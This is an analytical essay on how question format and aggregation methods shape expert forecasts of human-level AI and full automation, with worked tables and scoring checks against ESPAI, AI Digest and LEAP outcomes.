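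Forecasting teams can choose a by checking which value would have worked best on resolved questions. No comparable record exists for HLMI. If analysts borrowed a = 2 for the 2023 HLMI curve, the chance of HLMI by 2027 would fall from 10% to about 1%, while the 50% date would stay at 2047.

Extremizing therefore cannot correct a 50% date that is too early or too late, and none of the other methods can remove an error that all the experts share.

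## Combining answers given in different formats

Averaging many experts shrinks the errors that differ from one expert to the next, but it does nothing about an error that the question format gives to all of them. Suppose a format makes experts' dates too late by b years on average, and each expert's remaining error is independent of the others' and has variance σ². The expected squared error of the mean of n answers is

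b² + σ²/n.

Only the second term depends on n. The table uses a bias of 8 years and individual errors with a standard deviation of 15 years, so σ² is 225.

| Experts | b² | σ²/n | Typical error (square root of the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 225 | 17.0 years |
| 25 | 64 | 9 | 8.5 years |
| 900 | 64 | 0.25 | 8.0 years |

Going from one expert to 25 halves the typical error, but adding another 875 reduces it by only another half a year. With the extra experts, the analysts would also publish a narrower confidence band around the combined date, even though that date would be eight years too late.

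AI researchers' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the mean can't fall below a tenth of σ², and the typical error with 900 experts is 9.3 years. The extra error from this correlation would remain whatever format the experts answered in.

Averaging answers from two formats can reduce the bias, but only if the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, so that their errors partly cancel. Park and Budescu (2015) set out this condition for individual judges in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*. If both estimates are on the same side, the average keeps their average error, which limits the damage from the worse format but doesn't correct the error they share. In 2023, the 50% dates for HLMI were 2040 with fixed probabilities and 2057 with fixed years, and the midpoint is the middle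 of 2048. If HLMI arrives in 2050, the midpoint will be much closer than either date. If it arrives in 2035, the two dates will have been 5 and 22 years too late, and the midpoint 13.5 years too late.

### How the mix of formats moves the date

The median 2023 HLMI answers show how much the weights matter. If we join each group's answers with straight lines, the fixed-probabilities curve reaches 50% at 20 years and the fixed-years curve does so at 40. At 20 years, the fixed-years curve is at 30%, so the equally weighted average is 40%. That average then rises by about 1.17 percentage points a year and reaches 50% shortly before year 29.

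| Weight on fixed probabilities | Weight on fixed years | Combined 50% point |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | About 24 years |
| 50% | 50% | About 29 years |
| 25% | 75% | About 34 years |

For the survey's published aggregates, Grace and colleagues also give the formats equal weight, but they average the fitted curves of all respondents, which puts the 50% date at 2047. The 24-year figure matches that date only by coincidence.

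When analysts average over respondents, they weight each format by the share of people who received it. A team that gave fixed probabilities to three-quarters of its sample would therefore publish a date about ten years earlier than a team that gave fixed years to three-quarters, even if the two samples of experts were otherwise alike. That gap is twice the change in the HLMI date between the 2023 and 2024 waves.

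Analysts can avoid accidental weights by first combining the experts' answers within each format, then choosing the weights for the formats openly. Equal weights are reasonable when nobody knows which format is more accurate, as Grace and colleagues say of their own two. But equal weights aren't neutral, because the result depends on which formats the survey designers included. If a third group had divided 100% probability among time periods, and its running totals had matched the fixed-years answers, weighting all three groups equally would move the combined date from 29 years away to 32.

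### Pooling HLMI and FAOL

Adamczewski applies the same reasoning to the survey's two descriptions of full automation, HLMI and FAOL. He treats them as two framings of one question and combines the answers into a single estimate. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, which would have given it 69% of the weight, so he resamples the FAOL answers to weight the two equally.

| Estimate from the 2023 data | 20% | 50% | 80% |
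|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL median in the table is from his rerun of the original method and is slightly earlier than the published 2116. His pooled row also uses the median of the experts' probabilities instead of the mean, and it fits curves that pass through all three of each expert's answers. The change to the median must explain the early 80% date, because the HLMI curve doesn't reach 80% until 2110 and no average of the two original curves could reach it sooner. The pooling explains more of the 50% date. A straight-line mix of the two original curves reaches 50% in about 2080, and the true mix would reach it somewhat earlier because both curves flatten over time.

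Adamczewski argues for pooling because of how people use the results. He expects one headline number to spread whatever the analysts do, and thinks that publishing two makes it easier for readers to pick the one that suits them. He checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint, and seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those reported only HLMI, which in effect gives FAOL a weight of zero, and one reported both. Seven articles are too few to estimate the proportion well, but the preference for HLMI is clear.

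A more recent example is the review by Sarma and colleagues, which gives the HLMI date and its shift since 2022 but mentions the FAOL answers only as a difference of more than 69 years, so readers never see a date in the 2110s. The review also describes HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. This is a lower bar than ESPAI's "every task better and more cheaply", and it makes HLMI sound like a question about occupations, which is how ESPAI worded FAOL.

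The case for publishing each format separately is that a pooled date hides the survey's most important finding about its own reliability. Someone who reads "2073" can't tell that one group of researchers said 2047 and another said 2116. If respondents thought the questions described two different events, the pooled curve forecasts neither, and nobody will be able to score its accuracy. Separate dates also let readers choose their own weights for the formats.

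Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already pool answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, so anyone who objects to pooling in principle should want four curves rather than two. That is a fair criticism of the existing practice, but four curves would fit in one small table. He agrees that the separate results should be available, and has only moderate confidence that his single estimate is an improvement. The remaining disagreement is about the headline figure. A range such as "2047 to 2116, depending on the question" would be almost as short as a single date and harder to quote selectively.

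### Whether there is an opinion to recover

The word "bias" suggests that experts have a settled opinion, which the format distorts. Adamczewski mentions a more radical view, that expert opinion is "undefined or unstable". On this view, an expert has no curve in mind before the survey begins, and each question prompts her to turn some of her knowledge of AI into a number. A question about tasks might make her think of recent progress in programming, and one about occupations might make her think of surgeons, so neither answer is a distorted version of the other.

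If this is right, b in the formula can't be the distance from what experts "really think", though it can still be the distance from the date the milestone arrives. The spread of the answers can also come from the question format. Suppose all experts would give identical answers to the same question, but half receive a format that makes their dates 17 years later. The pooled answers would have a standard deviation of 8.5 years, which a reader would mistake for disagreement among experts.

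One result from 2023 fits the idea that part of the spread comes from the act of answering. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Of these, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot". Yet within the fixed-probabilities group, the middle 70% of answers for the time until a 50% chance of HLMI ranged from 7 to 50 years. This is weak evidence, because respondents may not have known what their colleagues thought.

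Adamczewski considers the issue rather philosophical and thinks some pooling is necessary to produce useful results, but the issue does affect what a better question could achieve in practice. If experts have a stable opinion, a better question might reveal it. If they don't, even a better question would produce only one of several possible answers, and averaging over formats would sample different lines of thought.

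### Rounded answers

Rounding errors mostly differ between experts, so they tend to cancel out in the mean. Suppose five experts would say 12, 17, 23, 28 and 34 years but round to the nearest ten. Rounding changes their mean from 22.8 to 22 and their median from 23 to 20. With more experts, the error in the mean usually shrinks further, but the median is still a round number.

For example, the median answer to the survey's question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, according to Portfolio, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When the analysts pooled answers to the three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had written 5% instead of 10%, the pooled median would have been below 10%. The doubling may therefore reflect a fairly small change of opinion.

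Averaging doesn't remove rounding error when everyone rounds in the same direction, and taking the geometric mean of odds increases the error if anyone rounds down to 0%.

Using several response scales could offset such a shared error, but the result depends heavily on how analysts combine the answers. In an extreme case, the college graduates' median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% in percentages and 1 in 15 million in odds. The mean of the medians is 2.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 17,000, more than 400 times lower. Analysts can't tell from the answers alone which figure is better.

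### Combining ranges that are too narrow

The simplest way to combine experts' ranges is to average the lower ends and average the upper ends. This is a form of horizontal averaging, so it keeps narrow ranges narrow. The result can even exclude every year the experts considered likely. For example, if one expert says 2030–2036 and another says 2050–2060, the average is 2040–2048.

Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2017), in *Combining Interval Forecasts*, compared this method with several other simple rules, using simulations and forecasts by professionals in their own fields. The best rule varied with how overconfident the forecasters were and how strongly their forecasts depended on one another.

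Park and Budescu describe results from a 2014 version of the work, in which 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage firm gave 90% ranges for five quantities up to three months ahead. With groups of up to 20 analysts, averaging the ends of the ranges or taking their medians produced ranges that were too narrow. Enveloping, which runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end, produced ranges that were too wide. With 20 analysts, they contained the true value almost every time, and their midpoints were less accurate. Fitting a bell curve to each analyst's range and then averaging the probabilities reduced the overconfidence and widened the ranges more slowly than enveloping did.

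Park and Budescu then tried a compromise called Quartiles. The combined range runs from the value that a quarter of the experts' lower ends fall below to the value that a quarter of their upper ends exceed. They tested it on 90% ranges from 33 traders at a German bank and 62 students. Individual ranges contained the true value only 33% of the time for general knowledge and 22% for economics and finance. Simply averaged ranges never came close to containing it 90% of the time, even in groups of 64. Larger groups gave more consistent results, but most of the error was bias, which sometimes grew under simple averaging.

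Quartiles did much better on those data, and better still on 80% ranges from another group of students. When it combined eight people's ranges, the results contained the true value 81.5% of the time. Averaging the endpoints, taking their medians and averaging probabilities never exceeded 65%. But in a third dataset, business students' 90% ranges for share prices already contained the true value 82% of the time. Quartiles made these ranges too wide, and taking the median endpoints worked best.

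Nobody knows which of these cases applies to AI milestones. Based on the percentiles Adamczewski reports for HLMI with fixed probabilities, Quartiles would give a range that starts between 2 and 5 years and ends between 50 and 100 years. This range would be an improvement if AI researchers are as overconfident as the traders, but an overcorrection if they are only slightly overconfident. Enveloping would be useless in a survey where some people answer "never".

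Taking the median of probabilities or extremizing would probably make matters worse, since both tend to concentrate the combined curve. The rules for widening ranges aren't designed to correct a shift in the 50% date, so they can't be relied on to close the gap between fixed-year and fixed-probability answers.

### Exaggeration for a prize

When players exaggerate to win a prize, the best way to combine their forecasts depends on whether they exaggerate in different directions. In the earlier contest, ten players believed an event had a 70% chance, and the stable outcome was for seven to report 100% and three to report 0%. The table shows the results of applying the main methods to their reports.

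| Method | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Mean | 70% |
| Mean, then extremized with a = 2 | 84% |
| Median | 100% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Undefined |
| Geometric mean of odds, capped at 1% and 99% | 86% |
| Geometric mean of odds, capped at 10% and 90% | 71% |

A tight cap comes almost as close to the players' belief as the mean does, because it discards most of the confidence they added. Extremizing can be useful when answers are honest, but here it moves the mean away from that belief.

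If all ten players instead reported 90%, the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds would all be 90%. Analysts who knew the size of the exaggeration could reverse it by extremizing with a power below 1, which pulls a forecast towards 50%. Here, a power of about 0.39 would restore 70%, but changing the prize is easier than correcting the answers afterwards.

### Asking each expert in both formats

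A survey could ask experts for forecasts in both formats, rather than giving each respondent only one as ESPAI does, and let them resolve any conflict. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, then a few pages later gives it a 30% chance for the same period. The software could plot all her answers on one chart, point out the conflict, and ask her to revise either answer and say why.

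Herzog and Hertwig (2009), as summarised by Park and Budescu, found that averaging two estimates from the same person can improve accuracy. The gain was largest when they told people that their first estimate was inaccurate and asked them to think of new reasons. Changing the question format might also prompt new reasons, though the participants were estimating quantities, not reconciling AI forecasts.

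Asking everyone in both formats would also measure the format effect more efficiently, because differences between experts cancel out. If answers in the two formats have a correlation of 0.8 across experts, this design would need about a tenth as many people as a split sample to estimate the gap equally precisely. Even a few hundred respondents could be enough to learn whether most experts shift a little or a few shift a lot.

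The main danger is that experts will copy their first answer to look consistent. Surveyors should randomise the order of the formats and keep the original answers. If the reconciled dates still depend on which format came first, the experts probably stuck to their first answers. If the dates converge, the experts may have a more stable opinion than their first answers suggested, though the shared date could still be wrong.

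Experts given different formats could also reconcile their answers with one another. *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* describes the Delphi method, in which individuals revise their forecasts after learning about the group's, and a version in which they share only their reasoning. In that version, the experts would see each other's reasoning without seeing a number to copy.

### Correcting by past error

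If one format's forecasts had consistently predicted dates that were too late, analysts could move its new forecasts earlier or give them less weight, but they would need a record of forecasts with known outcomes. *S0123 Combining Forecasts*, published by the UK government, describes forecasters in another setting who faced the same constraint. They combined their predictive distributions with equal weights, and planned to weight them by past performance once they had enough forecasts to compare with data.

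Forecasts of AI milestones are also hard to correct because a correction based on short forecasts has to be applied to long ones. Suppose experts using one format predicted milestones in five years that arrived in three. Two different corrections would fit these forecasts equally well. If the format adds two years to every forecast, a forecast of 24 years should become 22. If it lengthens every forecast by two-thirds, 24 years should become about 14.

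The milestones that have already arrived are also a biased sample, so a fair correction has to include those that haven't. Suppose experts gave each of ten milestones a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% date of 2030. If three arrived by the end of 2026, that would match the forecasts. But an analyst who looked only at those three would conclude that the format makes forecasts at least three years too late.

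### Tracking changes in a constant format

Even if nobody can remove a format's bias, it may cancel out when analysts compare two surveys that used the same format:

change in the answers = change in opinion + change in the format's bias.

The last term is zero only if the bias stays constant. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from wave to wave so it can report changes over time. For the 2022–2023 comparison, Grace and colleagues also tested the FAOL shift within the fixed-probabilities format alone, as they did for HLMI, and found it statistically significant (p = 0.0052).

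A question format can bias answers by a constant number of years or by a constant proportion of the wait. If the fixed-years format doubles every wait, a change of opinion from 20 years to 15 will appear as a change from 40 years to 30. The change in years doubles, but the wait still falls by 25%. Comparing percentage changes in the wait therefore removes a proportional bias, but comparing dates does not. The table gives these percentages for HLMI and FAOL, counting each wait from the year of the survey.

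| Waves | HLMI date | HLMI wait | FAOL date | FAOL wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 1 year earlier | 45 to 38 years (−16%) | 28 years later | 120 to 142 years (+18%) |
| 2022 to 2023 | 13 years earlier | 38 to 24 years (−37%) | 48 years earlier | 142 to 93 years (−35%) |
| 2023 to 2024 | 5 years earlier | 24 to 18 years (−25%) | 18 years earlier | 93 to 74 years (−20%) |

From 2022 to 2023, the FAOL date moved almost four times as far as the HLMI date, but both waits fell by about a third. The proportional changes were also similar in the next wave. Researchers may therefore have had a fairly consistent sense of how much closer full automation had come, even though the waits they gave in the two formats differed by a factor of four. From 2016 to 2022, however, the two waits moved in opposite directions.

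The bias could change for several reasons. In 2023, AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions and invited a wider pool of researchers, although Grace and colleagues found that the wider pool had no notable effect on opinion. People who remember the last published date might start from it when they answer. As a milestone gets closer, the fixed periods of 10, 20 and 40 years cover a different part of an expert's curve, so any pull towards those periods could grow, shrink or reverse.

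Running both formats in every wave provides a partial check on whether their biases change. In 2016, the regression on individual answers implied that fixed years made HLMI waits about 1.4 times as long as fixed probabilities did. In 2023, the combined curves gave a ratio of 2. The methods differ, and the 2016 estimate was uncertain enough to allow a ratio close to 2, so the effect may not have grown. Calculating the ratio the same way for every wave would give a better answer. A change in the ratio would mean that the bias of at least one format had changed, but a constant ratio would not rule out both biases shifting together.

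## Testing formats against what happened

In 2023, the two ESPAI formats produced 50% dates for HLMI that were 17 years apart, and only outcomes can show which was nearer the truth. HLMI can't be used to test this until it arrives or both dates pass, so for now a test has to use smaller milestones.

A fair test would randomly assign experts to one of two formats and ask both groups about the same events. Someone who doesn't know which group made which forecasts would decide whether each event had happened, using criteria written in advance. The testers would also need a single score that works for both kinds of answer. ESPAI already randomises the formats and asks both groups about the same tasks, but its criteria are less clear and it has no common score.

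### One score for probabilities and dates

The Brier score suits the fixed-years format but can't directly score a date. For that, forecasters use the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. If an expert names year q as her date for probability p, and the milestone arrives in year y, her loss is

p × (y − q) if the milestone arrives after q, and

(1 − p) × (q − y) if it arrives before q.

With a 90% date, she loses 0.9 points for each year the milestone comes after her date, but only 0.1 for each year it comes before. Honest reporting gives her the best expected score. If she moves her date for probability p slightly later, she loses 1 − p points per year of the move if the milestone comes before that date, and gains p points per year if it comes after. The expected loss and gain are equal when she gives exactly probability p to arrival by that date.

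The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole curve:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − A(t))² dt.

F(t) is the expert's cumulative probability, and A(t) is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 afterwards. Lower scores are better. The CRPS is the Brier score added up over every possible deadline, and it equals twice the average pinball loss over every probability from 0 to 100%. Analysts can therefore use it for either format once they have fitted a curve. They have to stop the sum at some year, because otherwise an expert who gives any chance to "never" would get an infinite score.

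In 2016, the median fixed-probabilities answers for an AI composing a top-40 song were 5, 10 and 20 years. Suppose the fixed-years group had answered 30%, 60% and 90% within 10, 20 and 50 years. Its actual median for 10 years was 27.5%, and the other two figures are invented. The values in the table come from joining each set of answers with straight lines, starting from zero.

| | Fixed-probabilities answer | Fixed-years answer |
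|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50% and 90% dates | 5, 10 and 20 years | About 3, 17 and 50 years |
| Total pinball loss for these dates, arrival in year 10 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| CRPS up to year 20, arrival in year 10 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| CRPS up to year 20, no arrival by then | 5.6 | 2.4 |

The fixed-probabilities answer scores better on CRPS if the song arrives before about year 14, and the fixed-years answer scores better if it arrives later. One milestone therefore shows only which curve was closer in that case. The result also depends on the curve fitting, because the fixed-years group gave no probabilities for dates before year ten, and its 10% date of about three years comes entirely from the straight line.

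### Leaving out milestones that haven't arrived

Scoring only the milestones that AI has reached, whose dates are known, favours whichever format gives earlier dates, because these milestones are mostly the ones that came early.

Suppose the fixed-years curve above is exactly right for a large set of milestones. In the first ten years, 30% of them arrive, spread evenly over the period. The table shows the average CRPS up to year 10.

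| Milestones scored | Fixed-probabilities curve | Fixed-years curve |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that arrived | 2.95 | 3.30 |
| All | 1.26 | 1.20 |

An analyst who scored forecasts only on the milestones that have arrived would prefer the wrong curve. The other 70% of milestones also provide evidence, because each year that a milestone fails to arrive counts against a forecaster who thought it would probably have arrived by then.

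### The 2016 forecasts after six and a half years

The forum reader who doubted that fixed-year questions consistently produce later dates also scored the 2016 ESPAI forecasts in February 2023. The reader avoided this bias by scoring all 32 narrow tasks, whether or not AI had achieved them.

AI Impacts asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't easily tell what a lab could have done, so the reader counted a task as feasible only if someone had publicly achieved it by February 2023. Because a feasible task could still take a year to achieve, the reader compared these results with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey.

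By this count, AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks. The 90% range, which allows for doubtful cases, is 7 to 15. The experts' median answers implied about nine tasks. The table compares the experts' Brier score with those of simple alternatives.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Experts' median answers | 0.21 |
| All waits 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| All waits 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| All waits divided by 1.2 | 0.24 |
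| All waits divided by 1.5 | 0.29 |
| Experts' answers shuffled among the tasks, one random draw | 0.31 |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 |

The reader rounded every forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%. For example, a task with a 10% date of 3 years and a 50% date of 10 years counted as 10%. The rounding made little difference to the score, though it looks unfair to the experts. Joining their dates with straight lines instead gives 0.22.

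The experts were better at predicting how many tasks AI would achieve than which ones. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share that AI did achieve, would also have scored 0.21, though nobody knew that share in 2016. The experts did have some idea of which tasks would come first, since their score was better than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27. The random shuffle in the table scored worse than that average.

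Several of the resolutions were open to dispute:

- **StarCraft.** An AI had beaten 99.8% of human players but not the very best. The reader first counted this as a success and then changed the verdict.
- **Python code.** The question described a system that had only a specification and some examples of sorted lists. Language models had seen sorting programs in their training data, so people disagreed about whether they qualified.
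- **Transcription.** The bar was a typical human listening to varied accents in a noisy room, and most published comparisons used professionals or cleaner recordings.
- **Angry Birds.** No AI had beaten the best players, but perhaps only because no leading lab had seriously tried. The task may have been feasible all along.
- **School essays.** The reader found no convincing case of a high mark for an essay written entirely by AI, and counted this as a failure. Others thought that ChatGPT or its successor had met the bar.

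Counting the essay as a success would raise the experts' score from 0.21 to 0.24. Dividing every wait in the experts' answers by 1.2 would change the score by the same amount. An effect of that size would be hard to detect in a test of formats while people still disagree about the outcomes.

The exercise did not test the effect of question format because it used only the fixed-probabilities answers. The fixed-years group had given probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years, and the first of those deadlines didn't arrive until mid-2026. Analysts can now score both groups at ten years with little or no curve fitting. For the top-40 song, the fixed-probabilities group's median answer amounts to 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. The fixed-years group's 27.5% scores 0.08 if AI had not reached the milestone by then and 0.53 if it had. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the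 2016 wave or any later one.

Comparing the two formats' forecasts with outcomes might not show which format is more accurate. Suppose one format gives 50% for every task, the other gives 30%, and the true probability is 30%. The better format's expected advantage is 0.04 Brier points per task, but with 32 independent tasks the standard error of the measured advantage is about 0.03. Testers would need more than 80 tasks for the expected advantage to reach two standard errors. AI tasks are not independent, so even 80 might not be enough.

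### The 2022 answers to the same questions

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander also graded the 2016 answers, using the dates by which the median expert saw a 50% chance of success. He found that six dates were too early and six too late. Only one 90% date, the one for Angry Birds, had passed without success.

He then did the same for the 2022 answers. This time AI had achieved nine tasks before the experts' 50% dates and none after. It had achieved eight of them before the 10% dates.

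The score of nine to none is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems, because no task could yet have been late. Alexander was writing in 2023, and the earliest 50% date in the 2022 answers was 2024. The eight tasks achieved before their 10% dates are stronger evidence. If those dates had been well calibrated, at most about three of the 32 tasks should have been achieved that early.

AI had already done some of the tasks when AI Impacts sent out the survey. An AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, yet the experts' median date for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that every task on the list was still unsolved. But that assumption can't explain their forecasts for the five tasks that, according to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT achieved three months after the survey closed. The experts had put those between four and ten years away. Because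 a single product achieved all five, these forecasts are closer to one mistake than to five.

Alexander suspects that the 2016 experts were partly lucky. He thinks people choose a wait that sounds right for a task's difficulty: a few years if it seems easy, five to ten if it is harder, and about fifty if it is very hard. They would choose much the same waits in any year. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later, half the shift that unchanged waits would have produced. In 2016 the usual waits happened to fit what followed, but in 2022 they were far too long for tasks involving language.

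His grading wasn't entirely consistent. He counted transcription and building a 3D scene from video as achieved when he graded the 2016 answers, but not when he graded the 2022 answers. Counting both tasks as achieved would make the 2022 forecasts look slightly worse.

Alexander used dates from the fixed-probabilities format for both waves, so the format can't explain why the results got worse. The state of AI changed between the waves, and so did most of the respondents, since only about 6% of those in 2022 had also taken part in 2016. Because accuracy can change this much from one wave to the next, anyone testing formats should compare them within a single wave.

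### The AI Digest forecasts for 2025

One-year forecasts are easier to check against outcomes. AI Digest invited people to predict where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

The 421 participants are better described as people who follow AI closely than as experts. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had worked in the field for five years or less. Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than ESPAI's respondents did.

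For each quantity, participants gave a single number and could add an 80% range. The table shows the median forecasts.

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
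| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Participants' forecasts were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified. They underestimated Cybench scores, OSWorld scores and especially revenue, and overestimated public concern. Some who explained their Cybench forecasts expected companies to avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny, so part of that error came from misjudging companies' behaviour rather than AI.

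Participants also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in four areas. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. All three levels rose. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, so that question couldn't be scored. The three medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, but three events are far too few to judge forecasting skill.

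The figures printed beside a question may have influenced the answers. The revenue question gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, based partly on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the outdated starting value gives about $14 billion, close to the median forecast. Tripling Epoch AI's figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated value accounts for a small part of the error. Most of the error arose because revenue grew almost fivefold. AI Digest could measure this influence directly by showing different starting values to random halves of the participants.

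The optional ranges were only slightly overconfident overall, unlike those in many earlier studies. Across the seven quantities, 702 of 906 valid 80% ranges contained the outcome, or 77%. Coverage went from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. (The OSWorld result in this count may predate a later correction to the outcome.)

This doesn't show that ranges are a better format for AI questions. Only about 35% to 40% of those who answered a question gave a valid range, and they may have been the ones who had thought hardest about their uncertainty. The same people answered several questions, so the 906 ranges are far from independent. To learn whether giving a range improved the forecast, AI Digest would have had to require one from a random half of the participants.

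Survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Everyone received the same questions in the same form, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of format.

### LEAP's forecasts of task length

In spring 2026, LEAP asked panelists for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides the measurements. It times human experts on each task and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve to each system's success rate. One way to write the curve is

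P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h the length at which the system succeeds half the time, and b how quickly success falls on longer tasks. The 80% point is h × 0.25^(1/b), so if b is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% point.

The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model's 80% figure was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

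The public's median was therefore already too low, and the experts' was only 18 minutes above the record, with more than seven months to go. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months. METR's chart had shown one about every four months, which would have led to more than 6 hours. All three groups answered in the same form, so the comparison tests the forecasters and the pace of AI.

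The measurement isn't entirely settled either. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the same model at 4 hours on METR's 80% chart, which would exceed all three medians. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) recalculated METR's 50% figures with more flexible curves, which predicted the results better. On those curves, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so a tenfold gain from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

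METR published newer results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, but it doesn't give the success rate. If models finish tasks of that length 50% of the time, the task length for 80% success would still be about 4 hours even if it were only a tenth as long. So all three medians will probably prove too low, though the final answer may depend on whether LEAP uses the old tasks or the new ones.

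If AI can complete a long benchmark task, that doesn't necessarily mean it can do equally long tasks at work. Naam estimates from Google's and OpenAI's own data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear or impossible requests. A panelist who had ordinary office work in mind could have given a much lower forecast without being wrong about AI.

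LEAP also asked the reverse question of when AI would reach 80% success on tasks of 8 hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Their forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 implies a doubling every seven months, but going from there to 8 hours in 2030 implies a doubling only every two and a half to three years. At the faster pace, AI would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027.

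Some experts may really have expected a sharp slowdown after 2026, and combining medians from two questions can create inconsistencies that aren't in any individual's answers. But panelists may also think about a trend differently when asked for a length at a fixed date than when asked for a date at a fixed length. Once AI reaches 8 hours, the institute could convert each panelist's two answers into implied growth rates and see which was closer to the measured rate.
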